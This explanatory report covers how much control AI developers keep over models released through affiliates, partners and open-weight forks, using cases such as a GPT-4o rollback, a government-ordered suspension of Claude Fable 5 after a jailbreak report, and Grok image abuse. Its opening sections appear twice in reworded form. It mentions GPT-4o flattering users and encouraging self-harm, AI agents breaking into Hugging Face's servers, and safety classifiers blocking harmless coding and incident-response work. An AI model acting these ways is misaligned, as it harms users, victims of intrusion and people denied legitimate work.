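# Developer control over AI models released through affiliates, partners and open-weight forks

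## Ways of releasing a model and what control over it consists of

The developer of an AI model, meaning the organisation that trained it and first released it, may let other companies in its group run the model, sell access through independent cloud and software firms, or publish the model for anyone to copy. How much control the developer keeps differs a great deal between these arrangements. Contracts and laws account for some of the difference, but most of it depends on who has the model on their own machines.

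### Weights, hosting and licences

A language model is stored in ordinary files as a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts billions of these numbers until the text a computer calculates from them is good enough to use. Anyone who has the files and enough hardware can run or change the model without asking the developer.

Most people never handle such a file. They use hosted access, in which an app sends their request to a data centre, computers there use the weights to work out a reply, and only the reply is sent back, so the host keeps the model. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper. He says some companies control the customer's interaction with the helper, while others let the customer take the helper home.

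An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Most releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, so the term "open source", which people often use for these models, usually overstates how open they are, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. The weights usually come with a licence, which is a permission to copy and use them, sometimes with conditions.

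Altering a model mostly means fine-tuning it, or training it a little further on new examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to write discharge letters in its house style, and somebody else can use the same technique to train a model to stop refusing requests. Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a hosted service, where the customer supplies the examples and the altered weights stay on the developer's machines. The developer keeps control in this case because it can inspect the examples and switch off the altered model, but it loses that control when the fine-tuning happens on somebody else's computer.

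### Affiliates, partners and forks

A developer can release a model through an affiliate, which is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same parent. For example, Meta trained the model behind the Meta AI assistant in WhatsApp and also owns WhatsApp. If the model's developers and WhatsApp disagreed about how the assistant should behave, Meta's management could settle the disagreement.

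A partner is an independent company that hosts, resells, tests or embeds the model under an agreement. For example, a programmer who opens GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from a Microsoft subsidiary, can pick Anthropic's Claude models from a menu. The developer has a contract with the partner, which has its own contract with the programmer. Partner arrangements vary, sometimes within one company. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers customers two ways to reach Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (AWS, 2026). AWS itself runs Amazon Bedrock, which ordinarily keeps customers' data within AWS's infrastructure. Anthropic operates the other service, Claude Platform on AWS, while AWS handles billing and login.

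A clinic whose patient records may not leave the building might download an open-weight model, fine-tune it on its own notes and run it on a machine on site. The result is a fork, which is a modified or republished copy that someone other than the developer runs. The clinic never signs anything with the developer or contacts it. If an employee then uploads the fork to Hugging Face, the most popular public library of models, strangers can download it and fork it again.

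### Six powers

A developer can lose some kinds of control over a model and keep others, so these routes need to be compared on each kind separately. Tse and colleagues mention three that ordinary risk management assumes are available: gating access, monitoring use and rolling back a release. A fuller list has six: admitting users, setting terms, observing use, correcting the model, withdrawing it and sanctioning misuse. A developer has each kind of control only if it can exercise it against a user's wishes.

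Admitting users means deciding who gets the model. In June 2026 Anthropic turned one underlying model into two products. Fable 5 went on general sale with safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that inspect requests and replies and block the dangerous ones. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of vetted organisations. This split works only if customers never hold the weights, because they could otherwise run the model without the classifiers. Other companies sometimes control access too. AWS opened Fable 5 to its accounts gradually, and GitHub (2026) explained at launch that at firms with a Copilot business or enterprise subscription, an administrator first had to enable the model.

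Terms are the conditions of use, and some have more force than others. At the weak end is an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses that binds nobody unless it is part of an agreement or licence. At the strong end, terms also control access to the model. According to AWS, customers could not call Fable 5 on Bedrock until they changed a setting and agreed to share data with the model's provider.

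That term was meant to let Anthropic observe how its model was used. It required everything customers typed and everything the model produced to be retained for 30 days, with human review, to catch patterns of misuse that no single exchange would reveal. The maker of a hosted model doesn't automatically see this data. The other Claude models in Copilot ran under an arrangement that GitHub calls Zero Data Retention, and on Bedrock the new rule meant that data left AWS's security boundary. Anthropic had to ask for this access, and admitted that asking hurt it somewhat with customers. Even a full log contains only the question and the answer, not what the user did next. Tse and colleagues similarly concede that providers of closed models can monitor usage but have only a narrow view of what happens downstream.

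Correcting a model means changing the weights, or the safeguards around them, for people who already use it. Withdrawing it means ending their use. Sanctioning misuse means penalizing the person responsible, by closing their account, reporting the matter to the authorities or suing. CBS News reports that in 2026 Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The company banned the accounts, reported them, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

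The biological weapons case also shows how much these powers depend on one another. Anthropic could punish only the misuse it could see, and closing an account was an effective penalty because Anthropic decided who got one. A developer that could not monitor use or control access would be unable to enforce a ban on weapons work.

### GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases that show how the six powers change with the release route. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users were then talking to. After the release, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Users' next messages went to the older model without their having to install anything.

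OpenAI also published gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. If the same fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have done little more than announce it and offer a repaired version.

| Power | GPT-4o, hosted | gpt-oss-120b, open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Admit users | OpenAI grants or refuses accounts | Anyone can download it, or copy it from someone who has |
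| Set terms | Users accept terms to get an account, and OpenAI can revise them | A licence accompanies the weights, but OpenAI must find a violator before it can enforce anything |
| Observe use | Requests pass through servers where OpenAI can keep records | Download counts, and whatever users choose to publish |
| Correct the model | OpenAI swaps the version behind the service for everyone | OpenAI can publish a new version, which holders may ignore |
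| Withdraw it | OpenAI stops serving it | OpenAI can take down its own download page, but copies remain |
| Sanction misuse | OpenAI closes the account | OpenAI must identify the person and go to court |

The two halves of this comparison rest on different evidence. OpenAI did roll back GPT-4o, but nothing in the account by Casper and colleagues suggests that it ever wanted to withdraw gpt-oss-120b. The claim that the gpt-oss-120b release "was not reversible" is therefore an argument from how files work. That argument seems unanswerable to me, but it concerns whether existing copies persist, not how convenient the model is to obtain.

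## Ways of releasing a model and what control over it consists of

A developer, meaning the organisation that trained a model and first released it, may let other companies in its group run the model, sell access through independent cloud and software firms, or publish the model for anyone to copy. The developer keeps much more control under some of these arrangements than others. Contracts and laws account for some of the difference, but most of it depends on who has the model on their own machines.

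### Weights, hosting and licences

A language model is a list of billions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them until the text a computer generates with them is good enough to use. The weights are stored in ordinary files, and anyone with the files and enough hardware can run or change the model without asking the developer.

Most people never handle such a file. They use hosted access, in which a request typed into an app goes to a data centre, computers there use the weights to work out a reply, and only the reply is sent back. The host keeps the model. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper. Some companies, he says, control the customer's interaction with the helper, while others let the customer take the helper home.

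An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that "open source", a term people often use for such models, usually overstates their openness, because most releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. Outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. The weights usually come with a licence, which is a permission to copy and use them, sometimes with conditions.

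Altering a model often means fine-tuning it, or training it a little further on new examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to write discharge letters in its house style, but somebody else can use the same technique to train out a model's refusals. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a hosted service, where the customer supplies the examples and the altered weights stay on the developer's machines. The developer can then inspect the examples and switch off the resulting model. It loses this control when the fine-tuning happens on somebody else's computer.

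### Affiliates, partners and forks

A developer can release a model through an affiliate, which is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same parent. For example, Meta trained the model behind the Meta AI assistant in WhatsApp, and it also owns WhatsApp. If Meta and WhatsApp disagreed about how the assistant should behave, Meta's management could settle the disagreement.

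A partner is an independent company that hosts, resells, tests or embeds the model under an agreement. For example, programmers can choose Anthropic's Claude models in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from a Microsoft subsidiary. The developer deals with the partner, which in turn deals with the programmer. Partnership arrangements vary widely, sometimes within the same company. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers customers two ways to reach Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (AWS, 2026). One is Amazon Bedrock, which AWS runs and which ordinarily keeps customers' data within AWS's own infrastructure. The other is Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates while AWS handles billing and login.

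A clinic whose patient records must stay in the building can download an open-weight model, fine-tune it on its own notes and run it on site, all without contacting the developer. The result is a fork, a modified or republished copy that someone other than the developer runs. If an employee then uploads the fork to Hugging Face, a popular public library of models, strangers can download it and fork it again.

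### Six powers

A developer can lose part of its control over a model and keep the rest, so comparing these routes requires breaking control into separate powers. Tse and colleagues mention three that are taken for granted in ordinary risk management: gating access, monitoring use and rolling back a release. A fuller list has six: admitting users, setting terms, observing use, correcting the model, withdrawing it and sanctioning misuse. The test for each is whether the developer can do it against the user's wishes.

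Admitting users means deciding who gets the model. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Fable 5 went on general sale with safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that inspect requests and replies and block the dangerous ones. Mythos 5, which AWS describes as the same model without those classifiers, went to a small group of vetted customers. This arrangement works only if customers don't hold the weights, because a customer who held them could run the model without the classifiers. Sometimes other companies also control access. AWS opened Fable 5 to its accounts gradually, and GitHub (2026) explained at launch that at firms with a Copilot business or enterprise subscription, an administrator first had to enable the model.

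Terms are the conditions of use, and they vary in force. An acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses, is weak because it binds nobody unless it forms part of an agreement or licence. The strongest terms also control access to the model. According to AWS, customers could not call Fable 5 on Bedrock until they changed a setting and agreed to share data with the model's provider.

That term was meant to let Anthropic observe how the model was used. The company required 30 days' retention of everything customers typed and everything the model produced, with human review, to catch patterns of misuse that no single exchange would reveal. The maker of a hosted model doesn't automatically see all of this. The other Claude models in Copilot ran under what GitHub calls Zero Data Retention, and on Bedrock the new rule meant that data left AWS's security boundary. Even a full log contains only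 the question and the answer, not what the user did next. Tse and colleagues concede that providers of closed models can monitor usage but have a narrow view of what happens downstream.

Correcting a model means changing the weights, or the safeguards around them, for people who already use it. Withdrawing it means ending their use. Sanctioning means penalizing the person responsible for misuse by closing their account, reporting them to the authorities or suing them. CBS News describes a case in which people used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts, reported them, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

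These powers depend on one another. Anthropic could punish violations it could see, and closing an account was an effective penalty because Anthropic decided who got an account. A developer that can't monitor use or decide who gets access can't enforce a ban on weapons work.

### GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Outside evaluators later found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version without users having to install anything.

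OpenAI also published gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face by the time Casper and colleagues wrote. If the same fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have done little more than announce it and offer a repaired version.

| Power | GPT-4o, hosted | gpt-oss-120b, open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Admit users | OpenAI decides who may use the service | Anyone can download it, or copy it from someone who has |
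| Set terms | Users accept OpenAI's terms, and OpenAI can revise them | A licence accompanies the weights, but OpenAI must find a violator before it can enforce anything |
| Observe use | Requests pass through servers where OpenAI can keep records | Download counts, and whatever users choose to publish |
| Correct the model | OpenAI swaps the version behind the service | OpenAI can publish a new version, which holders of the old one may ignore |
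| Withdraw it | OpenAI stops serving it | OpenAI can take down its own download page, but copies remain |
| Sanction misuse | OpenAI closes the account | OpenAI must identify the person and go to court |

OpenAI did roll back GPT-4o, but nothing in the account by Casper and colleagues suggests that it ever wanted gpt-oss-120b back, so their statement that the second release was irreversible is an inference from how files work. The inference is strong, but it concerns whether copies survive, not how easily people can get them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that ending service to a model can make it much less accessible. If the main download sites and cloud hosts dropped a model, many casual users would switch to others, and Tse and colleagues add that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run. Dropping the model would still not reach determined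 users who had kept a copy, and they are the people a recall on safety grounds would most need to reach.

Tse and colleagues describe open release as moving the capacity for oversight from the original developer to the people downstream. A company that fine-tunes gpt-oss-120b and sells access to its fork over the internet has all six powers over its own customers. It can refuse them service, log their use, patch the fork and shut it down, while OpenAI can do none of that to the company's fork. A developer can open a closed model whenever it likes but can never close it again.

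### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

When a developer rolls back its own update on its own service, that is a weak test of its power to withdraw a model. A harder test came in June 2026, when Fable 5 went from general sale to complete unavailability in three days, both on Anthropic's platforms and on its partners'. It stayed unavailable for about 18 days.

Anthropic released the model on Tuesday 9 June. On Thursday night, Amazon called administration officials to share a report on how its people had jailbroken the model, or got past its safeguards, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day. Export controls limit what a company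 may send abroad or make available to foreigners. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive, according to a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic carried out the government's order under protest.

The order barred only foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States, and it included Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Anthropic could open and close accounts, but it could not sort them by nationality at a few hours' notice, so it had to withdraw the models from everyone to comply.

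The partners also cut off access to Fable 5. Amazon's cloud business announced on 12 June that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*. GitHub suspended the model across every version of Copilot the same day but kept the other Claude models running. Google Cloud had offered Fable 5 since launch day, as announced in Gerstenhaber's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), and Microsoft had offered it in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. The evidence that these two cut off access is indirect but clear enough, because on 30 June Anthropic promised to re-enable access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible.

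On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) puts the group at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the government lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In a letter quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that exporting the models no longer required a licence, and that the company had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services and to Amazon Bedrock on 1 July. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed the Bedrock access that day.

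The June withdrawal involved several partners, but it was not a severe test of withdrawing a model through them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had little motive to resist, because they are American companies with every reason to respect an American export order, and Amazon had raised the alarm in the first place. The word "asked" in the AWS announcement matters because AWS itself had to cut off the customers on Bedrock. The June events don't show what would have happened if Anthropic had wanted to withdraw the model for its own reasons and a partner with paying customers had preferred to keep it. Anthropic would then have had to rely on its contract alone.

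During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier against the technique in Amazon's report. By Anthropic's own figures, the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Customers did not have to install the fix, but they also could not avoid its side effect of blocking more harmless coding requests than before.

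The parties disagreed about whether the shutdown made anyone safer. The government feared that hostile actors could get past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It later reported that every model it tested, including several of its own weaker models and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the outcome. If the results are right, the order removed a product from the market while the ability that worried officials stayed available elsewhere. Moonshot's leading models are open-weight, and a letter from the Commerce Department could not have shut down an open-weight model by Friday evening. Officials could have pressed American websites to stop offering the files,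 but copies already downloaded would have kept working.

### Control, influence, ownership and responsibility

On 12 June the Commerce Department controlled Fable 5, though it owned neither the model's weights nor Anthropic, and it did not have to persuade anyone. When the model became unavailable, Anthropic, not the department, apologised to customers.

Amazon had influence, which is the ability to change a decision that belongs to somebody else. It could not take Fable 5 off Anthropic's own apps, but its call to officials set off the events that led to the model's removal. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, which complicates the example and which Axios found puzzling in the circumstances. But Amazon's shares played no part in the removal. A security researcher with no stake in the company and a sufficiently alarming report might have had the same effect.

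Influence can be hard to distinguish from control until someone refuses a request. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners, and that OpenAI did so while objecting to the practice. An order would have had the same result. Bove relays a Politico report that officials had also asked Anthropic to pull Fable voluntarily, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted, an option he did not have against a directive.

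Ownership often exists without the other elements of control. Someone with ten shares in Alphabet owns a sliver of Google's Gemini models but cannot change their outputs, has no influence at the company, and will not be held responsible for the models' mistakes. OpenAI is in a partly similar position with a stranger's copy of gpt-oss-120b, because it cannot access or change that copy, whatever intellectual property it has in the weights.

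Responsibility means having to answer for what happens. GitHub had to answer to Copilot subscribers for the loss of Fable 5, and apologised for the disruption, though it had not made the model and nothing in its notice suggests that anyone had consulted it. Its responsibility was of the everyday, commercial kind, but legal responsibility and control can also lie with different parties, so knowing who could have stopped a fork does not establish who is liable for it.

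### What users gain from the developer's absence

Limits on a developer's power over a model often protect its users. The clinic with the model in its basement can put patient records into it because no one outside the building can observe the exchange. It would not have had that privacy with Fable 5 on Bedrock, which came with 30 days' retention and human review, and Anthropic acknowledged that the retention rule caused real problems with customers. Tse and colleagues add that people can run a local model where the internet is too unreliable for hosted access, and can fine-tune one themselves for local languages that the big developers have neglected.

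Open weights also help independent scrutiny, though less uniformly than their advocates sometimes imply. Outsiders can find faults in hosted models. Outside evaluation exposed the GPT-4o update, and Amazon's researchers got round Fable's safeguards. But outsiders cannot examine a hosted model's weights, which some research on how models work internally requires. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose open release let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. A researcher with a downloaded copy also doesn't depend on an account that the developer could close. Even with the weights, however, nobody can fully check how a model was made without its training data and code.

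Relying on a closed model also makes a firm dependent on a single supplier. Firms that had built on Fable 5 lost access to it on a Friday evening through no action of their own, while a firm running a downloaded model would have been unaffected. Hugging Face had a different problem with closed models when OpenAI agents broke into its servers in July 2026. Its staff tried to reverse-engineer the attack with advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, but the safeguards misclassified the investigation as an exploit attempt and blocked it. They used open-weight models instead, CBS News reports. A defender in the middle of an incident can't wait for a developer to adjust its classifiers. However, a company that needs a rented data centre to run a very large open-weight model still depends on a supplier, even if it can switch more easily.

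People disagree about how far these gains offset the risks, and few of those arguing about it are neutral. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that openness helps people find and fix vulnerabilities. Amodei, whose company sells closed models, replied that he thought the opposite at least as likely. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits may outweigh the added risk, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models, helped produce their framework. None of these parties has proposed a way to keep the gains and recover the control. It is hard to see what one would look like, because a switch that let a developer recall every dangerous fork would also let the developer, or a government with a directive,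 recall the copy in the clinic's basement.

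## Subsidiaries and other affiliates

A developer should find a model easiest to control when an affiliate runs it, because the same owner controls both companies. The parent is the company that controls the group, its subsidiaries are the companies it controls, and subsidiaries of the same parent are sister companies.

Control of a company usually comes from votes. Shareholders elect the directors and the directors hire the chief executive, so whoever has more than half the votes can eventually replace anyone who refuses an instruction. The largest investor doesn't always have that majority. A founder with a tenth of the shares can outvote all the other shareholders combined if the founder's shares carry ten votes each and the others carry one.

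A minority shareholder owns part of a company but can't outvote the rest, though it may have a board seat or a veto over large decisions such as a sale. Even investors that have put in billions, such as Amazon in Anthropic, are often minority shareholders. A joint venture is a company that two or more others own together. If two owners hold half each, neither can choose a majority of the directors alone, so the venture may not be a subsidiary of either.

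### What ownership gives a developer, and its limits

If a developer owns a company that sells a customer-service product built on its model, the developer can appoint the subsidiary's directors and, through them, direct the staff to add a classifier, hand over logs or switch the model off. Corporate groups also commonly keep their intellectual property in one company, which licenses it to the others, so the developer may be able to end the subsidiary's right to use the model.

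A partner has to do only what its contract requires. The right to decide whatever a contract leaves open, which economists call a residual control right, normally belongs to the owner. If users discover a kind of misuse that nobody had foreseen, the developer can tell its subsidiary how to respond, but it has to ask a partner. However, if the subsidiary keeps no records of its users, the developer knows no more about them than an outsider would until it orders the subsidiary to start keeping records.

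Directors owe their duties to the company on whose board they sit, not to the shareholder who put them there. This rarely limits the parent's control when the parent owns every share and the subsidiary can pay its debts. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, let the directors of such a subsidiary run it for the parent's benefit. The duty matters more when there are outside shareholders, because the directors can't sacrifice their interests to the parent's.

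A subsidiary must also obey the law of the place where it operates, whatever its parent wants. European data protection law, for example, has no general exemption for personal data that one company in a group passes to another, so a parent can't simply order a European subsidiary to send it every conversation. The law can also restrict a developer's own staff, as when the June 2026 directive barred Anthropic's foreign employees from Fable 5.

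A parent company is also not ordinarily liable for what its subsidiary does, even though it controls it. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about pollution at a chemical plant in Michigan, the US Supreme Court held that owning the company that ran the plant was not enough to make the parent liable, but that the parent would be liable for its own conduct if it had run the plant itself. The case concerned an environmental statute, and courts may not treat AI models the same way. If they do, a developer that sends its own engineers to operate a subsidiary's model would gain control but lose some of its protection from liability, so its lawyers may advise against it.

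### When the laboratory is the subsidiary

Some AI developers are owned by a larger company. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for more autonomy, and that Google had ended the talks without granting it. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group. These events show that the parent company decides how independent a laboratory may be, though they don't show that Google ever overruled DeepMind on a question of safety.

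A parent company that runs a search engine or social network has its own commercial reasons to want a model released early or with fewer refusals. The laboratory's researchers can object or resign, but they can't overrule the owner. The laboratory's promises about how it will release its models therefore depend on the parent's willingness to respect them.

### Grok on X and in the Grok app

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, bought the social network X in March 2025. By January 2026 the two were affiliates under a single holding company, and Elon Musk controlled both. Users reached Grok through X, through a separate Grok app and website, and through an API, which is an interface that lets other companies' software call the model.

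Around the new year, people on X used Grok's image editing to make sexualised pictures of real women, and in some cases of children, from ordinary photographs. On 9 January X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. Reporters quickly found that people could still make such images for free in the separate app. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Within days, *Guardian* journalists reported that they could still produce such material with the standalone version and post it on X. Journalists mostly tested X and the app, so there is less evidence about what the API allowed.

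The restrictions were uneven, at least between X and the app, even though xAI held the weights and didn't need any outside partner to agree. The products may have had separate safeguards that took different amounts of time to update, or the group may have cared most about the images that appeared in public on X. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right. One group owned every route to the model, so it could apply the same rule everywhere, but it still had to decide to do so.

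### Microsoft's GPT-4 tests in India

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor in 2022, but neither company was the other's parent. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before either company released them.

In a June 2024 *New York Times* article by Kevin Roose, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine containing the unreleased GPT-4 in India in 2022 without waiting for this board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that they had. Keach Hagey reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that one of OpenAI's directors learned of the breach from an employee in passing, not from the company's management.

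The board could approve or reject only what someone submitted to it. Microsoft could run the model on its own machines, and OpenAI could not dismiss the Microsoft managers who went ahead. If Microsoft had been a subsidiary, OpenAI would have had the authority to stop the test, but it would still have needed to know about it. The episode involved only one test of one model, but it is a rare documented case of a large investor bypassing a joint safety check.

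### Affiliates in three state laws

California, New York and Illinois use affiliation to decide how big a developer is. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, define an affiliate the same way. The definition covers parents, subsidiaries and sister companies, and it counts control that runs "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries".

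None of the three laws defines control. American securities rules, which define an affiliate in almost the same way, define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through votes, by contract or otherwise. A court could borrow that definition, though the state laws don't require it to. Under it, a shareholder with 40% of the votes might control a company whose other shares were widely held, and a shareholder with 50% might not control a deadlocked joint venture.

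All three laws apply to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Such a developer counts as "large", and takes on heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The thresholds are materially identical across the three states, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York originally defined large developers by computing power, then amended its law to use revenue instead.

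If affiliates' sales didn't count, a company with $2 billion in sales could put its AI researchers in a subsidiary that sold nothing, and the subsidiary would count as small. The rule also covers sister companies, so a laboratory has to add in their sales even if they have nothing to do with AI. Joint ventures can be affiliates in New York and Illinois because both states define a "person" to include them, along with groups acting in concert. The definitions cover only nongovernmental organisations, so a government that owned a developer apparently could not be an affiliate.

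Affiliates matter in the Illinois Act only for counting revenue. All three states define deployment as making a model available to a "third party", but none settles whether a sister company is one. A developer that gave its newest model to thousands of employees at a sister company could argue that this was internal use, not deployment. A regulator could reply that the sister company is a separate legal person.

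An earlier draft of the Illinois bill also used affiliation to decide who counts as the developer of a modified model. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the draft, Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), in May. Under it, whoever first trained a model would not count as the developer of a version modified by an "unaffiliated person". A developer could not have used this exemption by having its own subsidiary modify the model. The enacted Act doesn't contain the clause, so the question depends on its general definition of a developer.

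New York and Illinois also require large developers to name some owners whose stakes are far too small to give them control. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the developer must file a statement listing everyone who beneficially owns (that is, actually benefits from) at least 5% of it, and everyone who did so in the past five years. If the owner or ultimate parent is publicly traded, the threshold rises to 50%. Developers must renew the statement every year in Illinois and every two years in New York, or sooner if ownership of the model changes.

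### ASML's stake in Mistral

In September 2025, ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines used to print computer chips, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral AI, a Paris developer known for its open-weight models. The investment gave ASML about 11% of Mistral on a fully diluted basis, which includes shares that options and similar rights could still create (ASML, 2025). ASML also received a seat on Mistral's Strategic Committee, which gave it an advisory role in Mistral's strategy and technology decisions. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, was to fill the seat.

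On these facts, ASML and Mistral are not affiliates. ASML's 11% stake doesn't let it choose Mistral's directors, its advisory seat doesn't let it give Mistral's managers orders, and the two companies have no common parent. They could be affiliates if the investment agreement gave ASML a decisive say over who runs Mistral, but ASML would then be unlikely to have announced only an advisory seat.

ASML is both an investor in Mistral and a customer. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* credits Mistral's language model with supporting software coding and playing a pivotal role in the development of ASML's systems. With that much at stake, ASML can probably get Mistral to listen when it complains about a model. Mistral may also have some influence over ASML, since replacing a tool that engineers rely on is inconvenient.

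Mistral has since raised more money. The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026) reports that investors led by Samsung put in €3 billion in September 2026, at a valuation above €21 billion, and that ASML took part. The article doesn't give ASML's new percentage, but a rough calculation shows that it is far from a controlling stake. The new shares made up at most about a seventh of the company, so ASML's 11% would have shrunk to between 9% and 10% if it had bought none of them, and grown to less than a quarter if it had bought them all.

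If ASML and Mistral were affiliates, Mistral would pass the $500 million test on ASML's sales alone, which run to tens of billions of euros a year. Because they aren't, ASML's sales don't count. Either way, the state laws would apply only if Mistral had trained a large enough model and met each state's other conditions. If Mistral qualified as a large developer, it would have to name ASML to New York and Illinois as an owner of more than 5%, even though neither state would treat ASML as an affiliate.

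### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic uses ownership to decide which customers to refuse. It already barred use of its services in unsupported regions such as China, but companies from those regions kept getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any company whose ownership subjects it to control from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. This includes companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions.

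The rule reflects Anthropic's concern that an authoritarian government can put legal pressure on a parent company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that a subsidiary's staff would be unable to resist, even if the subsidiary is in Singapore and has its own directors and sensible policies. Anthropic also fears distillation, which means training a rival model on the answers of Anthropic's models. According to the *Financial Times*, as cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, the rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

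One objection to the rule is that ownership is a poor guide to how a company will behave. The rule excludes a Chinese-owned games studio in Canada that has never dealt with any army, but not an independently owned firm that plans to resell what it learns. An argument for the rule is that Anthropic can check who owns a company before the company does any harm, whereas Anthropic can observe misuse only afterwards, if at all.

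Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) describes Anthropic's rule as covering majority-owned companies, including their overseas operations. Anthropic's wording is broader, because it bans companies controlled from an unsupported region and gives majority ownership as one example of control. Checking for a majority owner is therefore not enough, because a 40% shareholder in an unsupported region could bring a company under the ban if it had the right to appoint most of the directors.

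Indirect ownership can be measured in more than one way. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Chinese company 36% of the software firm, less than the limit. But the Chinese company can choose the holding company's directors, who can choose the software firm's, so it has control at every step. The US Treasury follows the chain this way when it applies its own 50% rule to companies under sanctions. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify a method, though its general ban on control seems to cover the Singapore firm under either one.

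To apply the rule properly, Anthropic would need to know who owns each corporate customer, who owns those owners, where each of these companies has its headquarters, and whether any agreement gives a shareholder more power than its stake suggests. It would have to keep checking, because a customer that qualifies now may later change owners. Some countries don't publish the owners of private companies, and a customer that wants access has a reason to withhold information. Anthropic has more time for these checks than it had to sort users by nationality in June 2026, at least when a large company wants a large contract. It has far less information when an employee of an excluded company opens a small account with a personal credit card.

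## Partners that host, resell or embed a model

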